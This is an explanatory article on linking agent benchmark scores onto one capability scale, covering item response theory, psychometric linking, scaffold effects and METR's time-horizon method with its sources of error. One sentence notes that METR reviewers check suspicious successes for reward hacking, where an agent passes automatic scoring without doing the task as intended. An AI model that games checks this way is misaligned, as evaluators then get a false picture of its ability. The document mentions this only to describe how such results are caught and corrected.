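# Converting scores from different agent task suites onto a common capability scale

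## Why scores from different agent tests cannot be compared directly

An AI agent is a language model joined to software, called a scaffold or harness, that lets it use tools and act over many steps. Companies, universities and independent evaluators measure agents with task suites, which are sets of tasks run and scored in a common way. A published suite with a reported score is a benchmark. The score is usually a percentage. Most agents have been tested on only a handful of suites at most, and new suites keep replacing old ones as agents improve, so anyone who wants to compare two agents or follow progress over several years soon has to compare percentages from different tests.

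Several methods can put such results on one scale. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports an agent's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the agent succeeds at it about half the time. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both methods draw on item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together.

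### What a percentage depends on

If one agent scores 60% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and another scores 30% on the Remote Labor Index, the two scores measure different things. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks, mostly coding, that an agent does from a command line, and the score is the share it solves. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects in fields like 3D design, architecture and video. Human judges compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same brief, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent did at least as well.

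On Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solves 83.1% of the tasks, and a score of 60% would beat only one of the thirteen entries. On the Remote Labor Index, the same model scored 15.8%, which the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports as the highest rate up to then. So far as the two tests can be compared at all, 30% on the Remote Labor Index is probably a much better result than 60% on Terminal-Bench, but the percentages alone don't show this.

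Scoring rules also differ. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) tests whether agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. A language model grades each attempt against a list of pass-or-fail requirements, 8,316 in total, and the score for each paper is the weighted share of requirements met. An agent could therefore score 60% without fully replicating any paper, whereas 60% on Terminal-Bench means that it finished about 53 tasks. On three of the *PaperBench* papers, people with machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts, so 100% does not represent what a competent person can do.

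The choice of grader can affect a score as much as the scoring rule. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge on the Remote Labor Index, the judge accepted 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human judges had accepted 6.25%.

Scores also depend on the scaffold in which the model runs. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, and agents are scored on how few actions they need compared with people. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra at its maximum reasoning effort scored 62.7% in a standard scaffold that treats every developer's models alike. In an adapter that kept the model's earlier reasoning available between steps and condensed long histories, it scored 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at a lower setting. News stories then compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that the older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the standard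 scaffold. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage made this comparison without mentioning the different scaffolds.

That is an extreme case, but gaps of ten points are fairly common. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) points out that research papers treat differences of two to four points as real advances.

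*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how reliable the rankings are on 22 agent benchmarks. It used a reliability coefficient, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the things ranked. A coefficient of 1 would mean a ranking free of noise. The coefficient was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the underlying models. Adding any number of tasks of the same kind would have raised the figures for models by at most about 0.10, because the uncertainty came from having tried so few scaffolds. An agent leaderboard can therefore rank complete systems reliably while ranking the models inside them poorly.

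Scores can differ even between two versions of the same suite. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Some relied on outside software that later changed, some allowed too few computing resources, and some had instructions that did not match the automatic checks. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that the repairs raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code by 12.1%.

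Percentage scores near 0% or 100% carry little information about differences in ability. When the Remote Labor Index came out, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects, so agents of quite different ability had nearly the same score. Scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 are now close together near the top of the scale. The evaluation company Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models, and its *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) lists the top three scores between 85.8% and 87.6%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives more extreme examples. OpenAI's first GPT model and its much more capable successor GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while the far later o1 and o3 would both score close to the maximum on WinoGrande, an easy language test.

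### Linking tests through something they share

Schools faced this problem long before AI developers did. Psychometricians, who study the measurement of mental abilities, use the term "linking" for placing results from different tests on one scale. Linking always relies on something the tests share, or on something outside them to which each can be related.

The most direct design gives both tests to the same people, so that any difference between their two results comes from the tests, apart from chance. The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) notes that human test-takers tire and that the first test may give away answers to the second. A language model does not tire, and evaluators can run it on every question they have. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses language models as the "common persons" that connect one set of questions to another, and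 notes that testers can rarely get every human examinee to answer every item.

Shared questions can also link two tests when no one has taken both. Each of two groups takes its own test plus a common block of questions, called the anchor. Scores on the anchor show which group is more able, and any remaining difference between the main scores reflects the difficulty of the tests. The anchor has to cover the same content as the tests it links. Agent suites from different makers offer little scope for this, but a revised suite does. The 61 tasks that the Terminal-Bench team left unchanged could serve as an anchor between versions 2.0 and 2.1.

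Tests that share neither test-takers nor items can still be tied to an outside measure. The intelligence test that Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon released in France in 1905 grouped tasks by the age of child they suited, from 3 to 13, and gave each child's score as an age, a unit defined independently of the test. METR follows the same idea when it uses human working time to measure task difficulty. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) applies it more abstractly, to puzzles that ask for the next terms of a sequence. A puzzle's difficulty is the number of bits in the shortest description of the pattern plus the logarithm of the number of steps needed to run it, so it can be calculated before anyone has solved the puzzle. An outside measure is useful only to the extent that it matches what test-takers find hard. Hernández-Orallo checked this on twelve language models and found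 a rank correlation of −0.79 between difficulty in bits and success.

Vertical scaling is the closest equivalent in education to what AI evaluators want. It puts the tests for successive school years on one scale, so that a pupil's growth appears as a rising number. A single test wouldn't work for all years because questions suited to eight-year-olds are trivial for fourteen-year-olds. Testers commonly put some of the same questions in the tests for neighbouring years, and use them to link third grade to fourth, fourth to fifth, and so on. Models of intermediate capability link old, easy AI benchmarks to new, hard ones in much the same way.

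Vertical scaling has a mixed record. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, explains that pupils improve most on whatever their school is teaching that year. If division is taught in third and fourth grade, division questions will show fast growth then and slow growth later. The amount of growth on the scale therefore depends on which questions were used to link the tests, as well as on the statistical model and estimation method. Psychometricians have called the result a "folding ruler", and they do not treat scores from different levels as interchangeable.

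Making scores fully interchangeable, which is called equating, requires test forms that follow the same blueprint and are equally reliable, so that a test-taker has no reason to prefer either one. No two of the suites described above come close to meeting these requirements. A linked score is only an estimate of where a result would fall on a common scale.

Linking two suites also requires an unbroken chain of overlapping results between them. If one model has been tested on suites A and C, and another on C and B, then C connects A to B. Without such a chain, statistical software may still produce a number, but Hardy and colleagues note that it comes from the starting assumptions and not from the data. Their main source, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covers nine benchmarks and 54 models, and nine of those models appear on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues dropped every model with scores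 on three benchmarks or fewer, so that the remaining models would overlap enough to support a common scale.

### The logistic curve and item response models

Linking through shared test-takers or items requires some rule for how success falls off as tasks get harder. The usual choice is the logistic curve,

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)),

which rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1. It equals 50% at x = 0, 73% at x = 1 and 88% at x = 2, and by symmetry 27% at −1 and 12% at −2. Reading it backwards turns a success rate p into x = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds.

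The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch put this curve to work in 1960 in the simplest IRT model. Write C for a test-taker's capability and D for an item's difficulty. The Rasch model sets

probability of success = σ(C − D).

An item's difficulty, D, is thus the capability, C, at which a test-taker has an even chance of success. The log-odds of success are C − D. When two test-takers attempt the same item, D cancels and the difference between their log-odds is the difference in their capabilities, whichever item is used. When one test-taker attempts two items, C cancels and the difference in log-odds gives the difference in difficulty. Tests can therefore be linked through shared items, which allow the first comparison, or through shared test-takers, which allow the second.

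In the Rasch model every item has the same slope. A more flexible version gives each item its own:

probability of success = σ(α(C − D)),

where the slope α governs how fast success rises as capability passes the item's difficulty. Psychometricians call it discrimination. For a test-taker one unit above the difficulty, a slope of 3 gives 95% and a slope of 0.5 gives 62%.

A model with a separate slope for each item usually fits real data better, but it has drawbacks. Under the Rasch model, the number of correct answers determines the capability estimate for everyone who took the same items. With separate slopes, the estimate also depends on which answers were correct, because steep items count for more. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that two models with equal accuracy can then receive different ability estimates. The curves of two items can also cross, so that one item is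 harder for weak test-takers and easier for strong ones.

Ho and colleagues apply the formula with slopes to whole benchmarks, replacing the probability of success with the expected score. They acknowledge that a single number per model cannot capture everything a model can do, but use one for simplicity.

### Zero, unit and type of scale

The data don't determine the scale's zero point or its unit, so both are set by convention. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves each gap C − D unchanged, and therefore the predicted scores too. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60, GPT-4o at 1.77 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The Rasch model sets the unit by fixing the common slope at 1, so each additional unit of capability multiplies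 the odds of success by about 2.7.

What such numbers mean depends on their type of scale. The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified these types in 1946. An ordinal scale gives only an order. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences also mean equal amounts. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a natural zero, so "twice as much" makes sense.

*S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces a table that classes raw test scores as ordinal. Capability estimates from an IRT model are meant to be interval. It would be meaningless to call GPT-5 66% more capable than GPT-4 because their estimates are 2.65 and 1.60, since moving the zero would change that percentage. The step from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is about five times the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4o whatever zero and unit are used, but equal steps on the scale may not be equal gains in ability.

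### A worked example

Suppose all slopes are 1 and the difficulty of suite A is 0. Model X scored 50% on suite A and 27% on suite B. Model Y took only A and scored 73%. Model Z took only B and scored 50%.

X scores 50% on A, so its capability equals A's difficulty, which is 0. X scores 27% on B, which corresponds to log-odds of about −1, so B is one unit harder than A. Y scores 73% on A, so its capability is one unit above A's difficulty, at 1. Z scores 50% on B, so its capability equals B's difficulty, which is also 1. Y and Z therefore have the same capability, though they have no task in common and their raw scores differ by 23 points.

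Suppose X ran on suite B in a poor scaffold and would have scored 38% with a proper one. The log-odds of 38% are about −0.5, so B is only half a unit harder than A.

| | X scores 27% on B | X scores 38% on B |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of A | 0 | 0 |
| Difficulty of B | 1 | 0.5 |
| Capability of X | 0 | 0 |
| Capability of Y | 1 | 1 |
| Capability of Z | 1 | 0.5 |

Z has fallen half a unit behind Y, although nobody retested either model. Z's predicted score on suite A drops from 73% to 62%. Every other model known only from suite B drops by the same half unit. The one faulty score does not affect comparisons within either suite, but it changes every comparison between a model tested only on A and one tested only on B.

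Using more linking models reduces the effect of such a mistake. With ten of them, equally weighted, the same error in one would shift B by only a twentieth of a unit. Adding models helps little if the errors all run in the same direction, and Jo and Wilson argue that prompts and settings shift the scores of AI systems systematically rather than at random. A scaffold that handicapped every model on B equally would do no harm, since it would only make B a harder suite. It does harm when it handicaps the linking models more than the rest, for instance because older models ran in an early scaffold and newer ones in a better one.

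Errors of this size do occur. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scores 13.3% on the public games in the official scaffold and 38.3% when the scaffold retains the model's reasoning and condenses long histories. On a logistic curve with slope 1, the gap is 1.4 units, nearly three times the error in the example, though this conversion is only illustrative because ARC-AGI-3 scores measure efficiency rather than a simple success rate. If the lower score were the only link between ARC-AGI-3 and other suites, any model tested on ARC-AGI-3 alone, with the better settings, would be rated 1.4 units too capable.

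## Human completion time as a measure of task difficulty

METR's time horizon uses human working time as an external measure of both task difficulty and agent capability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks from three quite different suites.

Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) covers single steps in a programmer's work. For example, picking out the shell script from four files takes a person about three seconds. HCAST has longer tasks, mostly in software. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster takes 8 hours. RE-Bench has a few hard machine-learning engineering problems, where the aim is to get the best possible result. METR enlarged the collection in January 2026 and called the new version Time Horizon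 1.1 (TH1.1).

| Suite | Human time per task | Tasks, March 2025 | Tasks, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 1 to 30 seconds | 66 | 66 |
| HCAST | 1 minute to 30 hours | 97 | 157 |
| RE-Bench | 8 hours | 7 | 5 |
| Total | | 170 | 228 |

### Timing people

METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asked them to complete the tasks as fast as they could. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the agents. The March 2025 version used more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

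A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which is the average of their logarithms converted back into time. If three people take 1, 3 and 9 hours, the geometric mean is 3 hours, while the ordinary average is 4 hours 20 minutes. The geometric mean suits a scale on which the step from one hour to two counts as much as the step from ten to twenty, and it gives a single slow person less influence. METR instead rates every RE-Bench task at 8 hours. METR had no human times for 21 of the original tasks, so researchers estimated them.

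Human completion time depends on who does the timed work. Kwa and colleagues tried agents on a few of METR's own software issues and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. The professionals METR hired were also new to the projects they worked on. METR therefore advises readers of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page it updates with new results, to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

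### From scores to a curve

The three suites score their tasks differently, so METR first converts every result to a pass or a fail. SWAA tasks are already pass-or-fail. An HCAST task with a continuous score counts as passed if the score reaches a target, which is the same for people and agents. On RE-Bench, an agent passes if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. This standard is demanding because many of those people must have scored below the group's average.

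Each agent attempts each task eight times in the original study and six times in METR's more recent practice. Reviewers check suspicious successes for reward hacking, in which an agent passes the automatic scoring without doing the task as intended, and change the result where necessary.

Many tasks come in families of close variants, and an agent that can do one variant can often do the rest. METR therefore weights each task by the inverse square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

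METR then fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

probability of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t)).

Here t is the task's human time, and h and β are the two numbers to be estimated. The fitting procedure looks for the values that make the agent's actual pattern of passes and fails most probable. When t equals h the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon, and β is the slope. Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any other success rate p:

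horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

At 80% this is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum comments, quotes METR's original time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The ratio of the two horizons is 25/137, or about 0.18, so (1/4)^(1/β) = 0.18 and β is about 0.81. Together, h and β determine the whole curve. With this β, each doubling of human time cuts GPT-5's odds of success by about 43%.

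| Human time of task | Predicted success of GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 95% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 24 hours | 13% |

GPT-5's results on individual tasks were much more uneven than its averages over tasks of a given length. Of the tasks METR looked at that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human completion time therefore leaves out much of what makes a task hard for an agent.

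### Fixing difficulty in advance

The formula closely resembles the item response model with slopes, with ln h as the agent's capability and ln t as the task's difficulty. But ordinary IRT estimates difficulties from the test-takers' results, while METR sets them from human completion times before any agent has attempted a task.

Measuring difficulty by human completion time allows METR to fit each agent separately. Two agents can be compared even if they attempted none of the same tasks and no chain of overlapping results connects them. Running one agent in a poor scaffold lowers only that agent's time horizon, but an error in a task's human time affects every agent that attempted the task.

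METR also fits a separate slope for each agent, while IRT usually fits one for each item. Two agents' curves can therefore cross, so which agent ranks higher can depend on the success rate chosen. According to tdo, xAI's Grok 4 had a 50% horizon of 1 hour 50 minutes, ahead of OpenAI's o3 at 1 hour 32 minutes. At 80%, o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared the lead at 20 minutes, ahead of Grok 4.

Fitting a separate slope for each agent may not be worthwhile. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) compared a range of curves by how well they predicted results on task families left out of the fit. A single slope shared by all agents did best. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reached the same conclusion with their own tests, in which the shared slope did best on eleven of twelve measures.

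Nguyen and Fithian cite the Lexile Framework for reading as an earlier case of tying an abstract ability score to something outside the test. Lexile places readers and texts on one scale and calculates a text's difficulty from features such as sentence length and word rarity. A reader's score indicates which books would suit them. Sentence length is only a proxy for what makes a text hard, as human completion time is for tasks. Nguyen and Fithian find that difficulty for agents does not rise evenly with the logarithm of human time.

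### What changed with the tasks

If the time horizon is a property of the agent, it should stay about the same when the tasks change. TH1.1 was a chance to check this because it added longer tasks and dropped some flawed ones. METR (2026) explains in its February progress report that most of the original tasks took people 8 hours or less, which was becoming too short for the best agents.

The measured horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 9 minutes on the old tasks to 4 on the new ones, although the model had not changed. The horizon of the original GPT-4 of March 2023 fell from 5 minutes to 4. The later version had seemed nearly twice as capable as the earlier one on the old tasks, but the two were level on the new tasks.

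The estimated rate of progress also changed. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the TH1.1 results, put recent growth at about tenfold a year (a doubling every 3.6 months), compared with roughly threefold a year before 2024. The new tasks cannot account for all of this difference, because models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 143 days, or 4.7 months, on the original tasks.

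Kwa and colleagues warned that the level of any one horizon is less certain than the trend. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in how hard they are for agents, so a suite that happens to contain harder ones lowers every agent's horizon but barely changes the trend. METR usually accounts for sampling variation by repeatedly resampling the task families, tasks and attempts, and the resulting confidence intervals often range from half the estimate to double it.

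The doubling time can change when the human times come from a different source. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues with published estimates of how long each takes to fix. Growth was again exponential, but the doubling time was about 70 days, about half the 143 days on METR's own tasks. The estimates are for an engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues suggest that they may understate a contractor's time more on easy tasks than on hard ones, which would widen the measured gap between easy and hard tasks and make progress look faster.

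A few tasks can greatly change the time horizon estimated for a single agent. When METR left out the 34 publicly available tasks, most horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench. On four of its five tasks, Opus 4.6 passed at least 86% of the time, while Opus 4.5 had passed between 0% and 50%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks Opus 4.6 is just very good at optimisation problems. An analyst could reasonably have used only private tasks and would then have reported a much smaller advance.

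### Running out of long tasks

Opus 4.6 came close to the upper limit of TH1.1. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counts 19 tasks that take humans more than 8 hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. The 95% confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite, so it depends on extrapolating the curve beyond the task lengths for which METR had results.

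There are few failures on long tasks to locate the 50% point, so easy tasks have a surprising influence on it. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them. If the curve predicts 99.9% success and the agent manages 90%, the whole fitted curve becomes shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks that take humans under 15 minutes to successes. Although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

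A mistake in METR's fitting procedure had a similar effect. Until March 2026 the procedure penalized steep slopes, which made the fitted curves too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the reported horizon for Opus 4.6 from 14 hours 30 minutes to about 12 hours. The 50% horizons of weaker models, which lay well inside the range of task lengths, changed less.

On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. The scale has no upper limit, but METR needed tasks that the best agents would still fail.

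*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported new METR results for public models in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

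The human times for the new tasks appear less reliable than those for the old ones. Newsroom America describes the added tasks as "estimated" to take people far longer than the original ones, so at least some of the longest times on the scale are judgments rather than measurements. METR had already begun to rely more on estimates in TH1.1. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, it used an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks in that version, compared with about 12% in the original.

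Human completion time is also harder to interpret when a task takes weeks. METR would not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel. Cotra argues that most long projects can be partly divided in the same way. Several people can share a month's work on a website, though they could hardly share a one-hour debugging job. An agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might then make progress on projects of almost any size, if other agents managed the division of work. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since dividing up a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. A colleague of Cotra's has proposed the calendar time that a large team would need as a better measure of difficulty.

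### Errors in the human times

Human completion times are noisy. METR compared attempts by different people on the same tasks and estimated that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length. If the errors are independent, taking the geometric mean of four successful attempts narrows this range to a factor of about 1.6. For tasks without timed attempts, 80% of the researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4.

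Random errors of this size can bias the results, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times were overestimated. This makes the best agents appear to succeed at longer tasks than they do. METR tried two corrections. Capping every task at 8 hours lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10 to 15%. METR also added noise to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR considers this figure very uncertain, because adding noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

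Leaving out failed human attempts causes an error in the other direction. In the March 2025 data, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and METR averages only the times from successful attempts. Someone who gives up after six hours would presumably have needed longer to finish, so excluding that attempt makes the task look shorter than it is.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. Including the uncertainty in human times throughout the calculation widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

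The formula shows why the doubling time is so much steadier. Suppose every human time is too short by the same factor, say 1.5. Correcting this adds the same constant to every ln t and multiplies every fitted h by 1.5. The slopes, the predictions and the growth from one agent to the next stay the same. Only the date at which agents reach a given horizon changes. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a correction of 28 to 47% shifts that date by one to two months, and a factor of 2.3 shifts it by a little over four.

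An error that grows or shrinks with task length is more serious, because it stretches or compresses the scale. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data cannot rule out. If so, the recorded times for hard tasks are too short relative to those for easy tasks, and actual progress, measured in human time, has been faster than the trend indicates.

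The estimated times of the tasks added in November could cause a similar problem in either direction. Suppose the human times are right for 8-hour tasks, but tasks listed at 32 hours really take 16. An agent whose measured horizon rose from 8 hours to 32 would appear to have doubled its horizon twice when it had doubled it only once, so a measured doubling time of 3.6 months over that stretch would really be 7.2 months. Timing skilled people on a sample of the longest tasks would show whether the estimates are biased in this way, but each attempt would take several working days.

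## Converting scores from other fields into time horizons

Timing skilled people on new tasks in every field outside software would be slow and expensive. For *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), METR instead took existing scores from other benchmarks, estimated how long the tasks take people, and fitted the same kind of logistic curve.

### Where the human times came from

The study counts nine benchmarks, though its appendix gives human times for ten besides METR's own tasks.

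| Benchmark | Tasks | Source of human times |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software issues | Annotators' estimates |
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | Rule of thumb: 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems |
| MATH | Contest mathematics | One researcher's own timed attempts |
| Mock AIME | Harder contest mathematics | The exam's 180 minutes, divided among 15 questions |
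| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | Average of two experts' reported times |
| OSWorld | Using desktop software | Length of human demonstrations |
| WebArena | Using websites | Recordings of people doing the tasks |
| RLBench | Simulated robot-arm tasks | Length of demonstrations |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video |
| Tesla FSD | Self-driving | Distance driven, at an assumed 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways |

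Most of these human completion times are much rougher than METR's timings for software. The LiveCodeBench figures are based on how long Thomas Kwa, first author on the original time-horizon paper, took to solve similar problems while preparing for job interviews. The MATH times come from 28 questions that Kwa attempted, answering 24 correctly.

Where METR knew or could estimate how often people succeed at a task, it divided the human time by that success rate. This gives the expected total time if one person after another attempts the task until somebody succeeds. People completed 72% of the OSWorld tasks, so this adjustment raised all the human times on that benchmark by 38%.

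The correction matters far more for Mock AIME. METR assumed that the last question takes five times as long as the first, which gives about 5 minutes for the first and 24 for the last. It also assumed that a strong contestant has a 98% chance of solving the first question but only a 10% chance of solving the last. The last question therefore counts as a task of about four hours, longer than the whole exam. METR did not apply the correction to its own software tasks, because many of the human failures had causes that don't apply to agents. It acknowledges that omitting the correction may make software horizons look short compared with the others.

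### Two ways to fit the curve

The formula is the one METR uses for software, with an allowance for lucky guesses:

probability of success = c + (1 − c) × σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)).

As before, t is the task's human time, h is the agent's time horizon and β is the slope. The logarithms are now to base 2, so the log-odds fall by β each time the human time doubles. GPT-5's slope of 0.81 with natural logarithms is 0.56 with base 2.

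The new term c is the chance of guessing correctly. It is 1/4 for four-option questions and 1/1000 for AIME questions, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. It is zero for other tasks without multiple-choice answers. On four-option questions, an agent that knows half the answers and guesses the rest scores 62.5%, so its 50% horizon is the task length at which it gets that score.

Some benchmarks publish results for each task or for several difficulty levels. For these, METR can fit both h and β by maximum-likelihood estimation, as it does on its own tasks. Suppose an agent scores 88% on 10-minute tasks and 50% on 40-minute tasks. Its log-odds of success fall from 2 to 0 over two doublings of task length, so β is 1 and h is 40 minutes.

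A single overall score cannot determine both the slope and h, so for benchmarks that publish only that score, METR assumes a slope of 0.6, roughly the average on its own tasks. It then tries different values of h until the average predicted success over all the task lengths equals the agent's score. Only one value fits, because the predicted score always rises with h.

METR leaves a benchmark out of the main analysis if more than half of the agents have slopes below 0.25. At that slope, doubling the human time divides the odds of success by only 1.28, and METR considers the link between time and difficulty too weak for a horizon to mean much. The rule can't exclude a benchmark that has only an overall score, because the slope is then assumed to be 0.6 rather than measured.

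METR calculated the self-driving horizon differently, starting from the average time a Tesla drives itself before a human takes over. If the risk of a takeover is constant, the chance of driving for time t without one is exp(−t/k), where k is that average. This chance falls to 50% at k × ln 2, so a car that averages 100 minutes between takeovers would have a 50% time horizon of about 69 minutes.

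### How much depends on the assumed slope

If every task on a benchmark takes people one hour and guessing is impossible, the formula reduces to

h = 60 minutes × 2^(ln(p / (1 − p)) / β),

where p is the agent's score. A score of 90% has log-odds of 2.2. With a slope of 0.6, the horizon is 3.7 doublings above an hour, or about 760 minutes. With a slope of 1.2 it is only 1.8 doublings above, or about 213 minutes.

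| Score on one-hour tasks | Horizon at slope 0.6 | Horizon at slope 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 50% | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 75% | 213 minutes | 113 minutes |
| 90% | 760 minutes | 213 minutes |
| 95% | 1,800 minutes | 329 minutes |
| 98% | 5,380 minutes | 568 minutes |

The slope strongly affects the estimated horizon of an agent that scores near 0% or 100%, but has no effect at a score of 50%. It also affects the measured rate of progress. If the best score rises from 50% to 90% in a year, the horizon doubles every 3.3 months at slope 0.6 and every 6.6 months at slope 1.2. Correcting for guessing can also change the result substantially. On four-option questions, it lowers the horizon for a score of 90% at slope 0.6 from about 760 minutes to about 520.

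METR found this problem in its own results. LiveCodeBench publishes scores by difficulty level, so METR could compare the two procedures on the same data. With the fixed slope, the high scores of OpenAI's o4-mini converted to much longer horizons than with the maximum-likelihood fit, and progress looked faster. This happened because the true slope was far above 0.6. METR notes that for LiveCodeBench to have the same slope as METR's own tasks, the hard problems would have to take people 40 times as long as the easy ones. By the rule of thumb, they take only five times as long, which implies a slope of about 1.4.

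On METR's tasks, the horizons calculated from overall scores were within a factor of two of the original horizons, and usually within 25%. This is weak support for using the method elsewhere, because the slope it uses, 0.6, is the average on those same tasks.

Other benchmarks probably have flatter curves than METR's. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) found markedly steeper curves on METR's tasks and SWE-bench than on MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) and GDPval (work from 44 occupations). They used agents' results to estimate how long the tasks take humans, so the study is not an independent check on those times. They also criticise METR's approach for relying on separate rules of thumb for each benchmark, which they expect to become more fragile as benchmarks grow more varied.

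### The results in 2025

The best agents of early 2025 had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, contest mathematics, competitive programming and METR's own tasks, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons on OSWorld and WebArena were 40 to 100 times shorter, about two years behind the other fields, but growing at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving horizon doubled about every 20 months, compared with about every three months for Mock AIME. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

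These 2025 figures are now a poor guide to current agents, since METR's own measurements passed 200 minutes within a year. The large differences between fields still matter because they show that a horizon measured on software cannot simply be applied to other work. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes.

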